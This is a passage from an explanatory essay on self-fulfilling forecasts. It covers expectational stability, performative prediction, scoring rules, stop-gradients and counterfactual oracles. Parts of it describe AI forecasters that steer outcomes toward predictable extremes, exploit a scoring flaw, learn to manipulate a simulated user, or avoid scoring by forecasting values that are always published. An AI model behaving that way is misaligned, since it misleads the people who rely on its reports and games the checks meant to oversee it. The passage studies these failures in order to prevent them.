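A forecast can pass these tests even when most of its value comes from being published. The Board's forecasts return to 25 percent from any starting point, but 15 of those 25 percentage points come from the forecast itself. The startup's boom at 0.9 also recovers from small errors, though it is 50 percentage points above the baseline.

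Testing for flatness does not avoid this problem, because a slope describes only what happens when one published number replaces another nearby. Suppose a small bank has a 5 percent chance of failing this year. If any newspaper prints a forecast about it, depositors are frightened to see the bank singled out, and the chance jumps to 95 percent whatever the number is. The reaction function is perfectly flat, so a forecast of 95 percent passes the flatness and recovery tests, and it moves only one point for each point of change in the world, even though 90 of its 95 points come from the fact that a forecast was published.

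In the startup's case, the forecast whose small errors matter least is very different from the one that influences the outcome least. A forecast of 0.486 leaves the company's chance at its baseline of 0.4, but the slope there is about 1.15. The curve is flattest at a forecast of 1, which raises the company's chance by 55 percentage points.

### Learning by trial and error

Economists have their own version of the recovery test, which they developed to explain how people could come to have rational expectations in the first place. The economists George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja call it expectational stability. As Evans and Honkapohja (2004), in *The E-Correspondence Principle*, set it out, people hold a forecasting rule, the economy reacts to their forecasts, and the result may differ from what the rule predicted. The rule then moves gradually towards the result. For a single published number,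 this means:

dp/dτ = R(p) − p

Here τ is a notional time over which the forecast adjusts, rising when the outcome is above it and falling when the outcome is below it. A self-consistent forecast is expectationally stable if this process returns to it after a small disturbance, which happens when the slope is below 1. For rules with several parameters, the condition applies to the eigenvalues of a matrix of slopes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that with one feedback coefficient, the condition is simply that the coefficient is below 1.

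There is no lower limit, because people who adjust gradually don't overshoot. In a crop market, for example, farmers plant more when they expect a high price, and the larger harvest then lowers the price. Suppose the price is 30 − 2e, where e is the price they expect, so the self-consistent expectation is 10 and the slope is −2. If farmers first expect 11 and after that always expect last year's price, the price goes 8, 14, 2, 26 and then −22, which is impossible. If they instead expect the average of all past prices, it goes 8, 14, 8, 10, and then stays at 10.

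More generally, suppose people close a fraction g of the gap between forecast and outcome in each round. The error is then multiplied by 1 − g(1 − s) each time. When s is below −1, a small enough g makes the errors shrink. When s is above 1, the multiplier exceeds 1 for every positive g, so a smaller g only slows the growth of the errors. Correcting gradually can therefore stabilize a self-defeating forecast but not the startup's 0.8. The lecture slides *Adaptive Learning* use a separate term, iterative expectational stability, for the case in which people apply the whole correction each time.

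Real people learn from noisy data, and their learning affects that data. Evans and Honkapohja (2011), in *Learning as a Rational Foundation for Macroeconomics and Finance*, consider people who estimate their forecasting rule by least squares and update it every period. In a model with one feedback coefficient, the estimates converge to rational expectations with probability one if the coefficient is below 1 and with probability zero if it is above 1. These people mistakenly treat the economy as fixed while their changing forecasts alter it, but this mistake fades if the coefficient is below 1. If they give recent data more weight because they suspect the economy's structure is shifting, their estimates keep fluctuating around the rational expectations values.

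*The E-Correspondence Principle* also connects recovery with steadiness. It revives the economist Paul Samuelson's idea, published in the early 1940s, that knowing an equilibrium is stable can reveal which way it will move when conditions change. This works for a single-number forecast because 1/(1 − s) is positive whenever s is below 1. A better product raises the startup's stable forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, but lowers the unstable one, 0.8, because a stronger company needs less encouragement to take off. Stability guarantees the direction of the move but doesn't limit its size. A forecast with a slope of 0.99 eventually recovers from errors, but it moves by 100 points for each point of change in the world, within the limits of 0 and 100 percent.

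Evans and Honkapohja (1994), in *Learning, convergence, and stability*, list expectational stability and McCallum's minimal state variable (MSV) solution as separate ways to choose among equilibria. Expectational stability sometimes selects a single equilibrium. In a simple model where today's outcome depends on yesterday's outcome and on what people expect for tomorrow, two solutions can both be well behaved while only one is expectationally stable. More complex models can have several expectationally stable solutions.

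An outcome that the MSV criterion was meant to exclude can also be expectationally stable. The 2004 paper describes an economy in which today's outcome depends on expectations of tomorrow's, with two steady states that both have slopes below 1. A sunspot, such as a coin toss, can make the economy jump between values near these steady states, and people can learn to expect the jumps.

### Retraining a model on its own effects

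Machine-learning engineers meet the same problem when a model's predictions change the data it later learns from. They usually respond by retraining the model on the new data and redeploying it. In 2020 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, called a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model. In one of their examples, a coin's bias depends partly on a visible feature and partly on the model's own prediction. If the feature alone moves the chance of heads by μ, and each point of predicted shift adds ε points, the stable model predicts a shift of μ/(1 − ε), which is the same formula as in the recession example.

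They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change, β measures how strongly the data affect the direction in which training pushes the parameters, and γ measures how sharply the training penalty curves around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most this ratio. When the forecast is a single published number and the penalty is the squared error, β and γ are equal, and the ratio is the largest absolute slope of R.

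The startup's steepest slope is about 1.33, at a forecast of about 0.66, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. The theorem applies only when there is a single self-consistent forecast, which would leave the founder nothing to choose between. Retraining still converges for the startup, but to either 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the starting point.

Even when the guarantee applies, convergence can be slow. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), retraining slows as the strength of the feedback approaches 1. With the recession's slope of 0.6, an error shrinks to a tenth of its size in five rounds. With a slope of 0.99, the same reduction takes about 230 rounds, or nearly sixty years for a Board that publishes every quarter.

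Forecasters that would each be stable alone can be unstable together. Suppose a private bank also forecasts recessions and firms respond to both forecasts, so that the chance of a recession is 10 percent plus 0.6 times the Board's forecast plus 0.6 times the bank's. If both forecasters start at 10 percent and then keep publishing the latest chance, their forecasts rise to 22, 36, 54, 74 and then 99 percent. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) puts such influences in a matrix that records how strongly each forecaster affects each other one. Retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius, roughly the factor by which an error grows per round in the long run, is below 1. Here the radius is 1.2. If firms ignored the private bank, the radius would be 0.6, even though the bank would still publish forecasts and react to the Board's.

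It is easy to check whether a model is stable. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that an engineer needs only the data produced by that model, and that more than one model can be stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data that reach the forecaster never contradict the forecast.

### How hard it is to find a stable forecast

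When the feedback is too strong for retraining, even a cleverer method is very unlikely, in general, to find a stable model efficiently. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result holds even for a squared-error penalty and data that shift linearly with the model. They also prove that any method that learns by retraining and observing the result needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

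This matters for a bank's credit model with thousands of parameters, but not for a single published probability. An oracle can find a self-consistent probability by repeatedly halving the range. If it publishes 0.5 for a startup like the founder's, the chance is about 0.42, which is lower than the forecast, so there must be a self-consistent forecast below 0.5. Ten such trials locate it at 0.1, to within a tenth of a percentage point. But if the oracle tries 0.85 first, the chance is 0.855, so it searches upwards and finds 0.9. The calculation is easy, but the arbitrary choice of first trial still determines whether the startup's chance is 0.1 or 0.9.

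Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around the difficulty by letting the forecaster randomise. They use no-regret algorithms, which make a series of choices that in the long run do about as well on average as the best single choice in hindsight. They prove that picking at random from the models such an algorithm has produced is stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the resulting data. The proof makes no assumption about how people react, so it holds however strong the reaction is, and even if a small change in the forecast causes a large change in the reaction.

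In the bank example, the chance of failure jumps from 90 down to 10 percent when the forecast reaches 50 percent, because the government then rescues the bank. Ordinary retraining therefore alternates between forecasts of 90 and 10 percent forever. If the forecaster instead starts at 0 and then publishes the average of all the resulting chances so far, the forecasts go 90, 50, 36.7, 50, 42, 50, 44.3, 50 and approach 50 percent. A forecast picked at random from a long run of these is nearly stable, since about half of them lead to a rescue, but each individual forecast is still wrong by about 40 points.

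This method needs many rounds, and putting a new model into use can cost more than collecting data. A large platform might manage only a few dozen new models a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number of models that must be put into use to roughly d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted error. Their algorithm repeatedly rules out part of the space of possible models, then calculates a mixture that sets how often to use each model it has tried. It needs a convex penalty, one with no separate valleys to get stuck in, but again people's reactions don't have to be smooth. They also show that if the feedback ratio is at most 1, the average of the models in the mixture is itself a stable model, so the forecaster can use that model instead of randomising.

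For the startup, randomising adds more forecasts to choose from. An oracle that tosses a coin between 0.1 and 0.9 passes Farina and Perdomo's test, because it is right each time and any fixed number would do worse over many tosses. Economists would call this coin toss a sunspot, and it counts as a stable mixture. Averaging doesn't help either, because the feedback ratio is above 1. Forecasting the average, 0.5, would give the founder a 42 percent chance.

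### Recovering the part that doesn't depend on the forecast

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) comes closer to what the founder wants, because it separates an outcome into a part that depends on the model and a part that doesn't. In the basic case, the first part is proportional to the prediction, as in the recession example, and two rounds of retraining are enough to recover both parts. If the Board publishes 20 percent, the chance of a recession is 22 percent, and if it then publishes 22 percent, the chance is 23.2 percent. The forecast rose by 2 points and the outcome by 1.2, so the slope is 0.6. The part that doesn't depend on the forecast is 22 − 0.6 × 20 = 10 percent, and the self-consistent forecast is 10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25 percent.

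This method assumes that the Board can observe the chances themselves, but the Board sees only whether a recession happens. It would need about 1,700 comparable years to measure a chance of 22 percent with a standard error of one percentage point. The method suits a video platform with millions of viewers much better.

Hardt also shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge, however strong a self-fulfilling reaction is. With a penalty of strength δ, the forecaster publishes the latest outcome divided by 1 + δ. In the recession example, a penalty of exactly 0.6 would bring the Board's forecasts to 10 percent, the no-forecast baseline. The chance of a recession would then be 16 percent, so the forecast would be 6 points too low. The Board would also have to know the slope to set the penalty correctly. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding a penalty just to force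 convergence can remove the meaningful equilibria.

In Hardt's account, retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives but not their level. If three companies have baselines of 10, 20 and 30 percent and each has a slope of 0.6, their self-consistent forecasts are 25, 50 and 75 percent, in the same order. An investor who only wants to know which company is best can use those figures. But this depends on people reacting equally strongly to each forecast, and Hardt notes that the simple rescaling fails when they don't. For example, a company with a baseline of 20 percent and a slope of 0.6 has a self-consistent forecast of 50 percent, so it ranks above one with a baseline of 30 percent and a slope of 0.2, whose forecast is 37.5 percent.

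The founder's company doesn't fit the basic case because its reaction function is curved. If an oracle published 0.2 and then applied the two-round calculation, it would conclude that about 4 percentage points of her chance didn't depend on the forecast. If it published 1 first, it would conclude that about 61 points didn't. Her chance with no forecast is actually 40 percent.

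## What training for accuracy selects when forecasts are published

Developers usually train a forecasting system on past events, adjusting its parameters until its forecasts match what happened. Suppose the founder's oracle learned from ten thousand startups that succeeded or failed before it existed. No investor in those companies read its forecasts, so the forecasts didn't affect the outcomes. The oracle could fit this data with a rule that predicts what happens if it publishes nothing, or with one that predicts what happens after it publishes its forecast. Both rules give the same forecasts for all ten thousand companies, so they earn the same score. They disagree only about the founder's company, where the first gives 0.4 and the second gives 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9.

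Hudson and Treutlein say it is unclear how an oracle trained this way will behave once its forecasts can affect outcomes. They would like it to be "consequence-blind", meaning it ignores a forecast's effects when choosing the forecast. They think training is unlikely to produce such an oracle by default, and they know of no way to make it more likely. Even an oracle that predicts a world without its forecast could choose its answer for the effect on this world. They compare it to someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may give whichever answer will impress their friends.

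Developers could instead keep training the oracle on questions whose answers people read. What it learns then depends on whether the training gives it credit for its answers' influence on the outcomes.

### Two training signals

Under squared error, the penalty for a forecast p is (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If publishing p makes the chance R(p), the average penalty is:

(p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p))

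The first part measures inaccuracy and is zero when the forecast is self-consistent. The second part measures how unpredictable the event is. It ranges from zero when the outcome is certain to 0.25 when the event has a 50% chance. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the inaccuracy, but one with influence can also make the event more predictable.

Suppose the Board's economist learns by trial and error, publishing different numbers in many similar years and keeping those with the lowest average penalty. This method also rewards her for influencing the outcome. The self-consistent forecast of 25 percent has an average penalty of 0.1875. A forecast of 24 percent is slightly wrong, because the chance of a recession is then 24.4 percent, but its average penalty is only 0.1845. Her forecasts drift down until she publishes a forecast of zero. The chance of a recession is then 10 percent,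 and the average penalty is 0.1, the lowest she can get.

The other kind of training treats the outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it, ignoring that a different forecast might have led to a different outcome. Programmers call this a stop-gradient. A gradient shows how a small change in the forecast would change the penalty, and the stop-gradient leaves out the part of that change that comes through the forecast's effect on the world. If the economist publishes 25 percent, recessions follow a quarter of the time, so the upward and downward adjustments cancel and the forecast stays at 25 percent.

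Apart from a constant factor, the average adjustments under squared error are:

| Training signal | Average adjustment to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | R(p) − p |
| Credit for influence | R(p) − p + R'(p)(p − ½) |

With a stop-gradient, the adjustment is zero only when the forecast is self-consistent, meaning R(p) = p. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proves this for forecasts of two-outcome events. It also shows that small enough steps lead back to a self-consistent forecast if the slope of R there is below 1, which is the condition for expectational stability.

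Credit for influencing the outcome adds the term R'(p)(p − ½). When a higher forecast makes the event more likely, this term pushes forecasts below one half towards 0 and forecasts above one half towards 1. It leaves a self-consistent forecast unchanged only if the reaction function is flat at that forecast or the forecast is exactly one half.

For the startup, the penalties are:

| Published chance | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
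|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resulting chance | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Penalty for inaccuracy | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0084 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Penalty for unpredictability | 0.0475 | 0.0900 | 0.2133 | 0.1600 | 0.0900 | 0.0475 |
| Total | 0.0500 | 0.0900 | 0.2217 | 0.1600 | 0.0900 | 0.0500 |

An oracle that gets credit for its influence receives the lowest penalty by telling the founder either that her company is certain to fail or that it is certain to succeed. The two answers tie, and neither matches anything she might have meant by "based only on fundamentals". The baseline of 0.4 has the highest penalty in the table.

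Whether training rewards an oracle for influencing outcomes can depend on the training method. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes has a built-in stop-gradient, which means the gradient ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. Policy-gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, try out forecasts and reinforce the ones that score well, so they reward influence if people read the forecasts during training.

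### Distortion when the baseline is already right

Crediting forecasters for their influence also distorts forecasts when the baseline is self-consistent. In Chan's straight-line model, with a baseline of 0.7 and a drift of 0.25 towards the forecast, a forecaster who publishes 0.7 is exactly right and has an average penalty of 0.21. If she publishes 0.8, the chance rises to only 0.725, but her average penalty falls to 0.205, the lowest any forecast can achieve.

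The distortion is reversed in Chan's election, where a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. If the favourite would win with probability 0.9 without a forecast, an analyst who gets credit for her forecast's influence on the outcome should publish about 0.70. Enough supporters then vote to give the favourite a 0.83 chance of winning, which makes the result easier to predict than it would be under the self-consistent forecast of 0.777.

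Chan considers auditing forecasters and fining those who report anything but the baseline. In the first example, an expected fine of half the squared distance from the baseline lowers the best report from 0.8 to 0.75. Larger fines bring it closer to 0.7, but no finite fine makes it reach 0.7. Chan proposes paying forecasters a fixed fee whatever the outcome, so that only the fine depends on the report. An auditor would have to know the baseline to detect a false report, and Chan concedes that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

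### Four forecasters in one simulated world

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong compared several ways of learning in a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, a forecaster publishes a number x from −5 to 5. An outcome follows that depends partly on x and partly on chance, and the penalty is the squared difference between the two. The average outcome is:

- 2x + 2 if x is −1 or less
- x + 1 if x is between −1 and 1
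- −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 if x is 1 or more

Two forecasts are self-consistent, −2 and 4. Errors grow near −2 because the slope there is 2, and they shrink near 4 because the slope there is about −0.83.

The outcomes also become more random as x rises. Their standard deviation is 0 when x is below −2.5, 1 when x is between −2.5 and 1, and equal to x above that. So although a forecast of 4 is right on average, its average penalty is 16. Armstrong also added an artificial exploit in a tiny region around 2.5, where the forecaster gets a perfect score. It represents an output that hacks the scoring system or tricks the people running it.

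The simplest forecaster starts with a random number and then publishes the average of all past outcomes. It ignores its own influence on outcomes, so it learns much as it would with a stop-gradient. In 69.3 percent of Armstrong's 1,000 runs, it settled at 4. In the rest, it got stuck at −5, the lowest number allowed, where the average outcome is −8 and the penalty is 9. The split probably arises because about three in ten random starts fall below −2, where outcomes are lower than the forecasts and pull later forecasts down. In both groups, the penalty was lower during learning than after the forecaster settled.

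A second forecaster can choose only among the 11 whole numbers. It spends 1,000 rounds trying them all, then sticks with the one that had the lowest average penalty. Over 1,000 runs, it chose −2 in 50.3 percent and −3 in 49.7 percent. Both have an average penalty of 1. A forecast of −2 is right on average, but the outcomes vary around it. When the forecast is −3, the outcome is the same every time and the forecast misses it by 1.

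Armstrong then let the same method choose among 101 numbers, spaced a tenth apart. The best honest choice is −2.5, where the forecast is always off by a half and the penalty is 0.25. But the forecaster found the exploit when it tried 2.5, and it published only that number from then on.

The last forecaster learns only from the one round in ten in which the simulation withholds its forecast and publishes zero instead. The average outcome in those rounds is 1, so the forecaster soon settles on 1, the no-forecast baseline. If people read a forecast of 1 and react to it, the average outcome is 2.

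| How the forecaster learns | Forecast | Average outcome if people read it | Average penalty if people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages past outcomes | 4 or −5 | 4 or −8 | 16 or 9 |
| Picks the best of 11 numbers | −2 or −3 | −2 or −4 | 1 |
| Picks the best of 101 numbers | 2.5 | 2.5, through the exploit | 0 |
| Averages outcomes of withheld forecasts | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Armstrong drew the curve to produce these behaviours, so the percentages are weak evidence about real forecasters. But the forecasters in the table all learned by reducing squared error in the same world, and they ended up with six different forecasts. The only forecast that is both self-consistent and stable, 4, has the highest penalty.

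### Whether a better scoring rule helps

Squared error is one of many strictly proper scoring rules. When a forecast can't affect the outcome, these rules give a forecaster the best expected score only if she reports her true probability. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper rule always leads a forecaster who gets credit for her influence to report a self-consistent forecast, even when only one such forecast exists and the slope is below 1 everywhere.

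The proof starts from the fact that every scoring rule that rewards honesty also rewards predictability. Suppose half the banks in a country have a 20 percent chance of failing and the other half have a 40 percent chance. Under such a rule, a forecaster who can tell them apart must expect a better score from reporting 20 and 40 than from reporting 30 for every bank. Because the average chance of failure is 30 percent, reporting 30 for every bank earns the honest score at 30, meaning the expected score when the true probability is 30 percent and the forecaster reports it. The honest scores at 20 and 40 must therefore average more than the honest score at 30. The same argument works for any three probabilities, so at least one of the outer two always has a higher honest score than the middle one.

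Now imagine a world in which every forecast comes true, so that R(p) = p. The forecaster scores better at some probabilities than at others. Choose one that isn't the best, such as 0.6 under squared error, and change the world slightly so that only this forecast is self-consistent:

R(p) = 0.9p + 0.06

If she publishes 0.6, her forecast matches the true chance, and her average penalty is 0.24. If she publishes 1, the chance becomes 0.96, so her forecast is four percentage points too high, but her average penalty is only 0.04. A small enough change to the world always leaves the better-scoring forecast with some of its advantage, so a similar example exists for every strictly proper scoring rule and every self-consistent probability strictly between 0 and 1.

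These examples are not rare. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, there is zero chance that the best-scoring report is a self-consistent probability between 0 and 1. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the 2022 post that preceded their paper, explains the incentive with a betting market. Suppose a trader holds 100 contracts that each pay a dollar if a candidate wins, and buying one more would raise the candidate's chance from 60 to 61 percent. The trader should be willing to pay 62 cents for it, because that loses a cent on the new contract but adds a cent to the value of each of the other 100.

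Even among self-consistent forecasts, the choice of scoring rule can affect whether the startup succeeds. No strictly proper rule gives its best score to 0.8, which lies between the other two, and squared error scores 0.1 and 0.9 equally. Suppose the developers add a bonus of one point whenever a startup succeeds. The rule is still strictly proper, because a forecaster whose forecasts have no influence can't affect whether it gets the bonus. But when forecasts do influence outcomes, the bonus makes 0.9 score much better than 0.1. A bonus for failure would also keep the rule strictly proper, but it would favor 0.1.

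### Accurate reports at a price

Some scoring rules keep the inaccuracy small when a forecast has only two possible outcomes. For any limit on the slope of the reaction function and any permitted error, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a rule under which every best-scoring report is within that error of the resulting probability. In the earlier post's version, the stakes grow exponentially with the reported probability p, as e^(Kp), and the error is at most the reaction function's steepest slope divided by K.

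K has to be 60 to keep the economist within one percentage point when the slope is 0.6. A small error then lowers her score about 27,000 times as much when the true chance is 67 percent as when it is 50 percent. If the Board paid her by this rule, it might have to offer millions of dollars for accuracy at one probability and a few cents at another. An AI system trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes were low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. These rules still favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast, so the founder would get a forecast of about 0.9 under one version and about 0.1 under its mirror image.

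With three or more outcomes, such as recession, slow growth and boom, no proper scoring rule can make the largest possible error arbitrarily small. When people react only weakly to the forecast, that error is at least proportional to the strength of their reaction.

Oesterheld and colleagues also measured the errors in simulations. With two outcomes and a straight-line reaction with a slope of up to 0.5, the largest error under squared-error scoring is half the slope, so a slope of 0.25 can make a forecast wrong by 12.5 percentage points. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the largest error is about 5 points. Above 0.5, steeper slopes lead to smaller errors because the outcome follows the forecast more closely.

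One simulation with five possible outcomes used 1,000 random linear rules for how the outcome probabilities respond to a published forecast. It found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them, and the search was stopped after two minutes for each of the rest. The distance between the forecast probabilities and the resulting ones averaged 0.10, about the same as shifting 7 percentage points from one outcome to another, with a median of 0.076. The best-scoring forecasts were on average 0.15 away from the self-consistent forecast, which matches the probabilities it produces. The error depended somewhat more on how lopsided the self-consistent forecast was than on how strongly people reacted. Random reactions are a poor model of any real economy, but errors close to this size would matter in one.

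### Making forecasters compete

A forecaster has less reason to steer the outcome if she controls only a small part of the published number. Treutlein and colleagues analyse a simple prediction market that publishes a weighted average of its traders' forecasts and scores each trader separately. The less weight a trader has, the closer her report is to the event's actual chance after publication. Under squared error, a single forecaster of the recession would report zero, but 100 traders with equal weights would each report about 24.6 percent, and the chance would then be about 24.8 percent.

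*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) tries to remove the incentive rather than weaken it. One of its examples is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. Some patients have a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. A forecaster that gets credit for its influence does best by predicting exactly 70 percent for these patients, so they get no extra care and 90 percent of them die.

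The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and choose the treatment with the better prospects. This gives the forecaster a new way to cheat. Suppose it honestly reports that 20 percent of patients will die with extra care and 90 percent without. The patients get extra care, and the forecaster's average penalty under squared error is 0.16. If it falsely claims that 95 percent will die even with extra care, the hospital withholds the care. Only the honest forecast of 90 percent is then tested, and its average penalty is 0.09. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

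Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If there are two and both are honest, each gets zero whichever treatment the hospital chooses, so neither gains by steering the choice towards the more predictable treatment. For each treatment, the hospital relies on the most favourable forecast. If one forecaster falsely claims that 95 percent will die with extra care and the other honestly says 20 percent, the hospital provides the care. The liar's average penalty is then 0.72 and the honest forecaster's is 0.16, so the liar ends up with an average score of −0.56 instead of zero.

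If a forecaster instead exaggerates the benefits of a bad treatment, the hospital may choose it, but a rival can then win by reporting the treatment's real effects. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the option she would most prefer if she knew the true probabilities. He also proves that only zero-sum rules of this kind can produce this result while treating all outcomes alike. Both proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Forecasts for options not taken may still be somewhat wrong, unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random among the options she finds acceptable.

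He tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated user chose actions according to the network's forecasts, and the training deliberately gave the network credit for its effect on those choices. Without competition, the network became very accurate about the actions the user took, because it steered the user towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose, then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Under two versions of zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept rising.

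In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the user and compared zero-sum training with removing the credit for influence. When a network competed against an identical copy of itself, the results were about the same as with the credit removed, because the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way. When it competed against a slightly different version of itself, the manipulation faded faster and further than with the credit removed. Hudson suggests that small disagreements give the more accurate version an incentive to get its preferred action chosen, which moves the network out of a state where it would otherwise stay stuck.

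The method suits a hospital better than an economy because it needs a decision-maker who can list her options and commit to a way of choosing among them. In an economy, thousands of firms read a recession forecast and each makes its own decision. The options also have to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast about each restaurant but not about each dish. A forecast that she won't enjoy her meal might come true because it leads her to order something cheap.

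### Which forecast remains

A stop-gradient removes the incentive to influence people, but it doesn't determine which forecast they read. With one, the economist's forecast settles at 25 percent, including the 15 points that come from publishing it. As with retraining, the founder's oracle settles at 0.1 or 0.9 depending on where it starts, and developers often set a network's starting parameters at random. Treutlein and colleagues think using a stop-gradient is safer than having an oracle select the forecast that scores best. But they warn that an oracle with a stop-gradient may still change the world as it reaches a self-consistent forecast, and that the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence.

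Hudson and Treutlein mention that an oracle can be made to give a unique answer by having it predict a world in which a simpler forecaster's answer replaces its own. If the simpler forecaster always gave 0.5, the founder's oracle would give 0.42. That figure depends on which simpler forecaster is chosen, and the company's chance would be about 0.32 once the founder's investors had read the 0.42 forecast.

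Competition between oracles doesn't solve the problem either if their forecasts are not conditional on a decision. Suppose two oracles forecast a startup's chance of success, investors read the average, and each oracle's score is its rival's squared error minus its own. If both publish 0.9, both are right and their scores are tied. But if one switches to 0.1, the average falls to 0.5 and the startup's chance falls to 0.42. The oracle that switched is now closer to the true chance than its rival, so it wins by harming the startup. If both publish 0.1, neither can win by switching. This kind of competition therefore favours the bleak forecast.

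Treutlein and colleagues warn that developers can also unintentionally bring back credit for influence if they use a stop-gradient within each training run but choose among training methods by total score. Suppose a company trained ten copies of Armstrong's simplest forecaster and kept the one with the lowest average penalty once they had settled. If any had become stuck at −5, the company would keep one of those, because its penalty would be 9 rather than 16. That copy would miss by 3 every time, and the company would have discarded the copies whose forecasts were right on average.

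## Training on forecasts that were withheld

Developers can remove the reward for influence by scoring an oracle only on forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a system a counterfactual oracle, and they call hiding a forecast erasure. Each round has four steps:

1. The oracle makes its forecast.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase it, with a small probability such as one in ten.
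3. If the draw selects erasure, software stores the forecast where nobody can see it, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast.
4. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the forecast.

### Why the best report is the baseline

Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's report and S a proper scoring rule. Let I be 1 if the draw selects erasure and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is I × S(F, o). If the probability of erasure is q, the average reward is:

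q × E[S(F, o) | erasure] + (1 − q) × 0

The report can't change q, because the draw is random, and it can't change F in the erased rounds, because nobody reads it. The oracle therefore faces the ordinary problem that proper scoring rules were designed for, and its best report is E(F | erasure), the average outcome when the forecast stays hidden.

For the founder's startup, the average penalty under squared error in an erased round is:

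(o − 0.4)² + 0.4 × 0.6

The second part, the penalty for unpredictability, stays at 0.24 whatever the oracle reports, so the best report is 0.4. Because the forecast is withheld at random, 0.4 is also the baseline under do(no forecast).

The proof fails if the operators look at the forecast before deciding whether to hide it. Suppose the Board erases one forecast in ten but always publishes forecasts above 20 percent, because it feels obliged to warn the public. Squared error gives every scored forecast a negative reward, while published forecasts get zero. The oracle then does best by always forecasting 21 percent, because those forecasts are always published and so never scored.

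### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If no forecast is published, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero. If one is published, each company earns 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of its forecast. The network learned only from rounds in which its forecast was withheld. Its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in the rounds with published forecasts.

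A company with a baseline of 6 shows why. Once the network has learned to forecast 6, publishing that number produces a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A self-consistent forecast p would have to satisfy:

p = 4.2 + 0.6p

This gives 0.4p = 4.2, so p = 10.5. The same calculation for any company gives 1.75 times its baseline. Forecasting the baseline instead misses the published outcome by 30 percent of the baseline, or 7.5 for the most profitable company, and more training doesn't reduce this error.

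The experiment confirms the derivation, but in a world so simple that the result was expected. Whether the remaining error is a fault depends on what the forecast is for. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want its predictions to be self-defeating. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* warns that a medical model can stay accurate while its use harms patients, and adds that if the model becomes worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, this may indicate that using it has helped. But the founder's investors would be badly misled if they took 0.4 as a forecast of what will happen now that they have read it.

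### What readers see instead

Something has to appear in place of an erased forecast, and the oracle learns to predict the outcome that follows from the replacement. In the company experiment, profit is 6 when no forecast is shown but would fall to 4.2 if a zero were displayed. If the operators replaced erased forecasts with zeros, the network would learn to predict 4.2.

Armstrong's 2019 simulation replaces erased forecasts with zero, which is why its counterfactual forecaster settles at 1. On the same curve, other replacements would have given other forecasts:

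| Number displayed in place of the forecast | Forecast the oracle learns | Average outcome once people read that forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4 | −6 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the last row, the operators get a counterfactual oracle to produce a self-consistent forecast by displaying one in place of the oracle's own. With erasure, whoever designs the replacement chooses the target, rather than the oracle. This improves safety because people can inspect the designer's choice. Even showing a blank page is a choice, since its effect depends on how readers interpret it.

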